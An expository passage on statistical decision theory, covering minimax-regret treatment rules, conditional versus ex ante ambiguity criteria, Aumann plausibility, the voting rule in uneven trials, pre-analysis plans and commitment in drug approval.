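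2. After a bad signal, the expected target effect is (1 − p) × t − p × t, or −(2p − 1) × t. The worst case is t = 3, with a loss of 3(2p − 1).
3. After a good signal, the expected target effect is (2p − 1) × t. The worst case is t = 1, with a loss of −(2p − 1), which is a gain.
4. The two signals are equally likely, so the average of the worst cases is ½ × 3(2p − 1) − ½ × (2p − 1) = 2p − 1.

With a signal that is right 90 per cent of the time, always approving has a worst expected loss of 0 under the ex ante criterion and 0.8 under the conditional one. With a perfect signal, the conditional figure rises to 1. The conditional criterion therefore rates the rule worse as the signal becomes more accurate, even though the rule ignores the signal.

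The loss of 0.8 comes from using t = 3 after the bad signal and t = 1 after the good one. No single prior in the planner's set combines these two values in this way. Combining the two posteriors gives a belief in which the average target effect is −2.8 when the study effect is −2, and 1.2 when the study effect is 2. The overall average target effect is then −0.8, although she was sure it was 0.

### Aumann plausibility

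For a Bayesian, the average of her possible posteriors is always her prior, just as the health planner's two equally likely posteriors, 0.64 and 0.16, average to 0.4. Lim extends this property to sets. Take one posterior from the set that follows each sample, average them using the probabilities of the samples, and repeat this for every possible selection. The priors satisfy *Aumann plausibility* if the resulting averages are exactly the original set, with nothing added. (The name comes from the Aumann expectation, a way of averaging sets.)

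Lim's main theorem identifies the sets of priors that have this property. It assumes that the set of states is compact, that the set of priors is closed and convex, and that all the priors give the data the same overall probabilities. Aumann plausibility then holds if and only if the set of priors can be built from one fixed prior for what the data can reveal and, for each value of it, a list of beliefs about the target. The set must consist of all the priors that combine the fixed prior with one belief from each list. Lim calls such a set *partially identified ambiguity*.

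The belief that the bias averages zero breaks this pattern. Her set contains a prior that puts equal probability on −3 and 3, and another that puts equal probability on −1 and 1. If she could combine their parts freely, the set would also contain a prior that puts equal probability on −3 and 1, but that prior averages −1, so the set excludes it. Her belief about one study effect therefore restricts her belief about the other.

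Full ambiguity satisfies the condition because it has no such links. A Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood also satisfies it when drawn separately around a benchmark for each study effect, as in Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig's method. A neighbourhood drawn around one prior for everything generally does not. Lim takes the ex ante criterion as the standard and advises researchers to use the conditional criterion only when their priors satisfy his condition.

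### Must a planner keep her original priors?

Lim defends Aumann plausibility by considering actions that ignore the data. He proves that the condition holds exactly when, for every continuous loss and every finite list of actions, the ranking of such actions is the same under the original priors and the enlarged set. For example, a planner who is indifferent between always approving and always rejecting should not come to prefer rejecting because a signal arrives that neither option uses.

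Someone who uses the conditional criterion can reply that she never makes this comparison. She waits for the signal, then derives each posterior from one of her own priors by Bayes's theorem. The foreign belief appears only when somebody else adds up her worst cases across signals. In Lim's example, that belief would not affect her action if she is free to respond to the signal. Every prior favours approval after a good signal and rejection after a bad one, and the ex ante criterion recommends the same.

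In other problems the extra beliefs do affect her actions. One example is the doctor who knew that two thirds of her patients were infected, but not how a free test related to infection. Suppose half of all tests are positive. After either result, the probability of infection could be anything from 1/3 to 1, so averaging over the two results gives that same range instead of her original 2/3. The conditional criterion therefore leads her to toss a coin, although she would do better to ignore the test. Her knowledge of the overall infection rate links her beliefs about the two results, and she loses that link when she considers each result separately.

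Lim also proves that if the set of priors has the form his condition requires, a more informative experiment is never worth less to someone who uses the conditional criterion, so she never has a reason to pay to avoid free information. This result supports his advice better than the demand for an unchanged ranking does, because it concerns what the planner gains or loses by her choices.

The plan and the later choice can still differ when this condition holds. The priors in Aradillas Fernández and colleagues' problem satisfy it, yet the planner wants 79 per cent before the estimate and 70 per cent after it. Lim attributes the remaining difference to genuine caution. The conditional criterion allows the target effect to vary with the estimate, even when the trial effect is the same. He accepts this because no data could reveal such a dependence.

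But the trial data couldn't reveal whether the bias averages zero either, and Lim does not let the conditional criterion override that belief. A planner may be just as sure that chance variation in a trial of volunteers is unrelated to how her own patients will respond. If so, the enlarged set contains beliefs she rejects, even though her priors about the target effect alone are unchanged. She can't avoid this by choosing her priors more carefully. Lim notes that when every sample is possible in every state, no set of more than one prior can both respect the sampling distribution in this way and remove the conflict over timing.

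The conditional criterion still has the advantage of being usually much easier to compute than the ex ante one, which matters in a problem with 14 trials or a model of a whole economy. It also lets a planner defend her choice from the data she has. Under the ex ante criterion, a planner who chose 79 per cent after a positive estimate would have to explain to her patients that the figure makes up for the 21 per cent she would have chosen after a negative one.

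## Whether a minimax-regret rule still persuades once the data are in, 2009 to 2026

A planner can struggle to defend a rule she chose before seeing the data, even when the trial patients are exactly like her own. Stoye ended his 2009 paper on treatment choice with such a case, which Lim and Park discuss. Coin tosses assign treatments to 1,100 patients. By chance, 1,000 of them get the standard treatment, and 550 of these recover. The other 100 get the new treatment, and 99 recover. Under the minimax-regret rule, the planner keeps the standard treatment.

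This is the voting rule for trials that assign patients by coin toss. The innovation gets 99 votes from the patients it cured and 450 from those the standard treatment failed to cure, or 549 in all. The standard treatment gets 550 votes from its own cures and one from the innovation's single failure, or 551. Lim and Park write the comparison as an index:

100 × (0.99 − 0.5) − 1,000 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 49 − 50 = −1.

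Because the index is negative, the rule selects the standard treatment, even though the innovation's cure rate is 44 percentage points higher and the standard error of that difference is less than 2 points.

### The prior behind the choice

A Bayesian can defend her action after the data arrive by showing that it is best under her posterior. A minimax-regret planner has no posterior, and if every result could occur in every state, she learns nothing by updating every possible prior. Lim and Park propose that she update only the least favourable prior, the one nature plays in Wald's game. The minimax-regret rule is a Bayes decision rule against this prior, so the action it assigns to a sample is best under the resulting posterior, except perhaps for samples with probability zero. The planner can then ask whether anyone who had seen the data could hold that posterior.

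In the 1,100-patient trial, nobody could believe a least favourable prior. Such a prior puts weight only on states where the rule's regret is highest. Regret under the voting rule depends only on the size of the difference between the two cure rates, and it peaks at a difference of about 0.75/√1,100, or 0.023. Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior gives probability 1 to a difference of exactly this size, in one direction or the other. Someone who starts with such a prior rules out all other differences, whatever the data show, yet the trial's estimate of 0.44 is more than 22 standard errors from 0.023.

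The least favourable prior in Stoye's proof explains the choice. Under it, one treatment cures 51.1 per cent of patients and the other 48.9 per cent, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The standard treatment leads by just two votes in the trial, so the probability that it is better rises from 50 to only 52 per cent.

The planner can reply that she never believed this prior. She chose the rule because its average regret is at most about half a cure per 100 patients in every state. Lim and Park agree that the prior need not describe her beliefs. But her guarantee is a form of initial precision, which means it holds on average over all the trials that could have occurred. If she is free to choose after this trial, she needs a reason that applies to it, and the least favourable prior does not give her a believable one.

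### How uneven the groups have to be

The example is extreme, because if a fair coin assigns 1,100 patients, the chance that 100 or fewer get the innovation is about 1 in 10¹⁸⁷. A planner who saw such a split would conclude that the coin was not fair or that someone had recorded the data wrongly.

If the trial's designers had chosen the group sizes themselves, the voting rule would no longer be the minimax-regret rule. With groups fixed at 1,000 and 100, the voting rule's maximum regret is about 41 cures per 100 patients, compared with just under 1 for the empirical success rule. *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments* (Masten, 2023) finds that empirical success can still perform poorly in designs with unequal groups, and that equal groups are preferable when prior information does not favour any treatment.

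But the voting rule can conflict with the evidence even without such an odd split. Suppose a trial of 1,000 patients ends as follows.

| | Innovation | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 475 | 525 |
| Cured | 460 | 493 |
| Not cured | 15 | 32 |
| Cure rate | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| Votes | 492 | 508 |

The planner keeps the standard treatment by 16 votes, although a one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.013 in favour of the innovation. When nearly everyone recovers, most patients count as votes for the treatment they received, so the count mainly reflects which group is larger. About 12 per cent of trials this size have groups at least this uneven.

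Lim and Park simulated a million trials of 1,000 patients to see how often the voting rule keeps the standard treatment even though a test at the 5 per cent level favours the innovation. They report that the probability is not negligible, particularly when cure rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent. In a normal approximation, it is about 6 per cent for cure rates of 94 and 96 per cent, and practically zero for 49 and 51 per cent.

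The conflict in the table arises because Stoye's prior puts both cure rates near one half, which the data contradict. Lim and Park's argument about effect size does not explain it, since the least favourable difference for 1,000 patients is 0.024, close to the estimated 0.029.

Equal groups remove the conflict, because the voting rule then always picks the treatment with the higher observed cure rate. Even when coin flips determine the group sizes, using the empirical success rule barely weakens the planner's guarantee. With 1,100 patients, both rules have a maximum regret of about half a cure per 100 patients.

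The two rules differ more in other states. If the true cure rates are 90 and 92 per cent, the planner picks the worse treatment about 25 per cent of the time under the voting rule and 12 per cent under empirical success. This improvement does not affect the minimax-regret comparison because regret in these states is below the maximum under either rule. The planner therefore has a good reason, before seeing any data, to prefer empirical success. The example is a stronger argument against choosing a rule only by its maximum regret than against judging rules before the data are seen.

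### Eighteen subgroups in a Saudi experiment

Lim and Park also look for the conflict in data from an experiment that Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott published in 2020. In it, 500 Saudi men guessed how many other men supported women working outside the home, and most underestimated this support. The experimenters told a random half of the men the true figure, then let every man choose between a cash bonus and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among the informed men, 32 per cent chose to sign their wives up, compared with 23.5 per cent of the others.

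A policymaker might want to decide separately for different kinds of men. Lim and Park grouped the men by twelve characteristics, such as education and confidence in their guesses, and by combinations of two or three characteristics. They kept the 18,291 overlapping subgroups that had at least five informed and five uninformed men. They then compared the voting rule with a one-sided test and with the sign of the estimated effect.

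| Voting rule | Other rule | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold information | 5% test: provide | 3 |
| Provide information | 5% test: withhold | 10,304 |
| Withhold information | Sign of estimate: provide | 994 |
| Provide information | Sign of estimate: withhold | 552 |

At the 10 per cent level, the first kind of conflict occurs in 21 subgroups. Some of these contain the same data under different labels, so Lim and Park count 18 distinct cases, two of which are also significant at 5 per cent. In one, 7 of 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. The vote is 24 to 22 against providing information, although the p-value is 0.041. Few men signed up in either group, so most counted as votes against their own group's treatment, and more of them had been informed.

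These cases are weak evidence of a practical problem, because they are 21 of 18,291 overlapping subgroups and the p-values are not adjusted for the number of comparisons. In the subgroup of 46 men, the least favourable effect is about 11 percentage points. The estimate is 17 points with a standard error of 10, so the least favourable effect remains plausible.

Disagreements with the sign of the estimate are more common, at about 8 per cent of subgroups. In 552 of these subgroups, the policymaker would provide the information even though fewer informed than uninformed men had signed up. This choice may be hard to defend even if the estimate is uncertain.

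In the most common disagreement, the planner provides the information under the voting rule and withholds it under the test. Lim and Park blame the test in these cases, in line with Manski's criticism of significance tests, and they blame the minimax-regret rule when it is the more cautious of the two. They argue that minimax regret is already a cautious criterion, so a more cautious rule must be too strict. Their verdict therefore depends on which choices seem reasonable after the data are in and on whether the planner wants to change her mind.

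### Two studies and one policy

In their second example, which does not depend on uneven groups, a policymaker has estimates from two studies, each with a standard error of 1. She knows that the policy's effect in her own population is within 2 of the true effect in the first study and within 1 of the true effect in the second. The first estimate is 5 and the second is −0.05.

In 2021 Kohei Yata derived a minimax-regret rule that covers this problem. Under this rule, the policymaker ignores the first study and introduces the policy only if the second estimate is zero or positive. She therefore rejects it when the second estimate is −0.05. Yet the first study alone suggests a benefit, since its estimate of 5 is still 1.04 after subtracting 1.96 for sampling error and 2 for the difference between populations.

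Under every least favourable prior, the policy's effect in her own population is either 1.132 or −1.132. The true effect in the first study is then at most 3.132. Lim and Park point out that an estimate of 5 is nearly two standard errors above that maximum.

The mismatch is in fact larger. Ignoring the first study is best for every possible pair of estimates only if that study provides no information, meaning that its true effect has the same distribution whether the policy is good or bad. Only effects between −0.868 and 0.868 are possible in both cases. The estimate of 5 is more than four standard errors above that range.

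The estimates are also surprising under the policymaker's assumptions, which allow the true effects in the two studies to differ by at most 3. The estimates differ by 5.05, and even if the true difference were 3, a gap this large would occur only about 7 per cent of the time. A careful policymaker might doubt the limits of 2 and 1 before she doubted her rule.

She could fix this case by also introducing the policy whenever the first estimate is at least 5. Her maximum regret is about 0.507 under Yata's rule, and this change would raise it by only about 0.00001. As in the medical trial, she can avoid an action she would later reject by accepting a very slightly higher maximum regret.

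### Two criteria that a planner would not abandon

Lim and Park go further and change the criterion. They start from what the planner will do after each sample and define the ex ante criterion to match. For every possible sample x, she needs a probability m(x) and a set Q_x of probability distributions over the states, which she will use if x occurs.

Under *dynamically consistent minimax loss*, she chooses the rule d that minimises

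Σ over x of m(x) × {the maximum over π in Q_x of [Σ over s of π(s) × L(s, d(x))]}.

Under *dynamically consistent minimax regret*, she replaces the loss L(s, d(x)) with

L(s, d(x)) − the smallest L(s, a) over all actions a.

She takes the maximum for each sample separately, then adds these maxima. As in the Bayesian calculation, the total has one part per sample, and she can minimise each part on its own. The action that is best in the plan is therefore still best once the sample arrives. A person who uses these criteria is a consistent planner in Siniscalchi's sense.

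Lim and Park derive the first criterion from three conditions on her preferences:

- when only the sample affects the outcome, she maximises expected utility;
- when two rules differ only after one sample, her ranking of them does not depend on what they do after other samples;
- after each sample, she follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for a set of priors.

The second condition is Savage's sure-thing principle, applied only to samples. The regret version requires weaker conditions on how one option's ranking depends on the others, since an option's regret always depends on the other options.

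Q_x can also be defined without a prior, as the set of all distributions over the states inside a confidence set. The criterion is then a form of Manski's as-if optimisation. In the two-study example, at a confidence level of 95 per cent, the intervals for the policy's effect are 1.05 to 8.95 from the first study and −3.00 to 2.90 from the second. These intervals overlap from 1.05 to 2.90, so the policymaker introduces the policy.

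With two treatments, a planner who uses an interval that extends equally far on both sides of the estimate always chooses the treatment with the better average. That choice can be hard to defend too. Suppose one patient gets the innovation and recovers, while 900 of 1,000 recover on the standard treatment. The innovation has the better average, but an exact 95 per cent interval for its cure rate runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. If the standard treatment's rate is 90 per cent, adopting the innovation risks a regret of almost 88 percentage points, while keeping the standard treatment risks only 10. The planner's choice therefore depends on which kind of interval she uses.

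### What the new criteria require and give up

Lim and Park consider it less demanding to form beliefs about samples than to form a prior over states. A development economist may be unable to assign probabilities to every way people could respond to a cash grant, but may know from experience what results studies of such grants tend to produce.

In simple problems, however, the two kinds of belief are equivalent. In the two-state example, signal 1 has probability 0.3 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. Putting its overall probability at 0.6 implies a prior of 1/2 for each state, because 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6. Someone who does so could then use Bayes's theorem. The economist's position makes more sense when many states produce the same distribution of data, as in problems with partial identification.

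The probabilities m(x) also do not affect what she does after any sample, as long as each is positive and she can choose any rule. They matter when she compares whole rules, for example because she can use only simple ones.

She gains consistency but gives up Wald's guarantee across all states. In the two-study example, the rule based on the overlapping intervals has a maximum regret of about 0.63, a quarter higher than Yata's 0.507. She can give up much more. If she lets Q_x contain every distribution after either signal in the two-state example, she never wants to change her plan. But that plan is to toss a coin, which raises her worst expected loss from 1/4 to 1/2.

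Consistency alone therefore cannot justify a criterion. Almost any criterion for choosing an action after seeing the data becomes consistent if the planner defines her ex ante criterion as its average. She still has to defend the sets Q_x, and she may want to know how the resulting rule performs across states before she adopts it.

### When the planner really has to commit

None of this is a problem for someone who must choose her rule in advance, such as a designer of treatment software. Dominitz and Manski consider the ex ante view appropriate for her. She can still test the rule on invented patient records before release and replace it if she dislikes the results.

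Dominitz and Manski want decision theory to improve people's welfare in practice. They contrast this aim with axiomatic theory, which values consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. A planner who shares their aim will ask how much dynamic inconsistency reduces welfare before she tries to remove it.

Their own proposal in November 2026 is to soften the list of possible states. The planner gives every state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, and multiplies its regret by that number. The degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. For a rule chosen ex ante, she minimises

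the maximum over s of (the membership of s) × (the rule's regret in s).

Weighting regret by membership would give a planner grounds to reject the voting rule before the trial. Suppose she has 1,100 patients and gives full membership to states in which both cure rates are at least 80 per cent, and a membership of one half to the rest. The maximum weighted regret of the empirical success rule then falls from about 0.5 to 0.4 cures per 100, while that of the voting rule stays at 0.5.

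A decision maker who minimises maximum regret within Wald's framework has to judge each state's degree of membership in advance, and Dominitz and Manski say that sample data should not change it. If she instead maximises the sum of welfare across states, weighted by membership, she can update the weights with Bayes's theorem.

### Plans that researchers file in advance

Researchers often commit themselves through a *pre-analysis plan*, which Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-analysis Plans*, describes as a precise account of the analysis, written before the researcher examines the data. It can specify the variables, how to clean the data and which regressions to run. If researchers must also report everything they planned, they have much less room to search the data for results they like. Olken cites Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, who showed that researchers with opposite agendas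 could have assembled two opposite but coherent sets of findings from the same project by selecting only the positive or only the negative significant results.

The reason for committing here is a conflict of interest between two parties. *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) models an analyst who sees the data and a decision maker who sees only what the analyst reports and can't check whether anything was left out. The two could be a drug company and a regulator, or a researcher and a journal editor. A company that tests a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one significant result, and could report only that one.

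If the analyst sends no plan before seeing the data, the decision maker cannot carry out many rules she would like to use. A plan makes more of them possible and lets her draw on the analyst's expertise. For hypothesis tests, Kasy and Spiess find that it is best for the analyst to register a valid test in advance and for the decision maker to assume the worst about any statistic the report omits. If the plan names three outcomes and the report covers two, she treats the third as unfavourable.

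This argument does not apply to a health planner who analyses her own data and wants the best for her patients, because nobody is selecting results to influence her. She may still have other reasons to keep to her plan.

### Departures from a plan

Many researchers depart from their plans for reasons unrelated to bias. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, describe an experiment on sleep among poor workers in Chennai. The researchers had planned to measure net savings, but found that participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended, and decided deposits were a better measure. If they had foreseen the withdrawals, they could have planned to measure deposits instead.

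Plans can't cover everything. One 50-page study had a 159-page plan, and its follow-up work needed ten more plans totaling another 368 pages. Sarfati and Vilfort show that even a Bayesian researcher may want to depart from a plan if she can't include every contingency. Suppose she must name one main outcome, employment or consumption, before seeing the data. She picks employment, but the data make consumption more informative. An unrestricted Bayesian would have planned to choose between them after seeing the data, and would have no reason to depart from that plan. The minimax-regret planner in the 1,100-patient trial, however, had listed every possible result and still wants to change her action.

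In a 2023 survey of experimental economists, 83 per cent supported departures from a planned analysis if researchers disclose them, and 74 per cent wanted clearer norms. Sarfati and Vilfort propose reporting the unplanned estimate with a correction. The researcher describes the *deviation set*, the set of samples that would have led her to report that estimate. She then computes a confidence interval that contains the true value 95 per cent of the time when the sample falls in that set. Like Kiefer's conditional confidence, the 95 per cent is a long-run frequency over a set of samples, but here the researcher describes the set after seeing the data.

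Suppose she reports an extra estimate only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. One possible correction is to find the true effect for which her estimate would be the median of the estimates she would report.

| Estimate, in standard errors | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.97 |
| 3 | 2.7 |
| 2.1 | −2.7 |

The correction barely changes an estimate far above the cut-off, because she would almost certainly have reported it anyway, but it greatly changes one just above the cut-off. If she departs from the plan for a reason unrelated to the data, such as a better statistical method becoming available, she needs no correction.

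With the correction, readers can interpret an unplanned estimate, but a planner must also decide what to do. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a "normative pre-analysis plan", in which a researcher fixes the estimator and the decision rule before collecting data, and states which policies she is considering and what measure of welfare she wants to maximise. She could apply Lim and Park's check to imagined samples while writing the plan. If she would refuse to follow the rule after some likely result, she can choose another rule before collecting the data.

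### Approving drugs

A drug regulator has a further reason to keep to a published rule, since companies decide which drugs to test partly by predicting what it will approve. Suppose a trial costs a company $10 million and approval is worth $100 million. If a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of approval, testing it brings in $5 million on average, which is $5 million less than the trial costs. If the regulator instead approves every drug whose estimated effect is positive, the chance rises to 50 per cent and the company gains $40 million on average after paying for the trial.

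Suppose a promising drug narrowly misses the 5 per cent standard. The trial is over, so the regulator's decision can't affect whether the company runs it. Approval may then be better for patients than rejection. But if companies learn that the regulator makes such exceptions, more of them will test drugs that are unlikely to work. The regulator can therefore have good reason to reject a drug that it would approve if companies never learned of the decision, even if it has a single prior and no aversion to ambiguity.

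Under the international guideline on trial statistics that American and European regulators adopted in 1998, a company may amend its protocol, but only analyses in the protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory. An analysis the company thought of after seeing the results can still suggest what to study next.

The need to be predictable is a reason for the regulator to keep whatever rule it has published, but not a reason to choose the voting rule in the first place. The regulator could commit just as firmly to the empirical success rule or to a significance test, and companies could predict its decisions just as easily.
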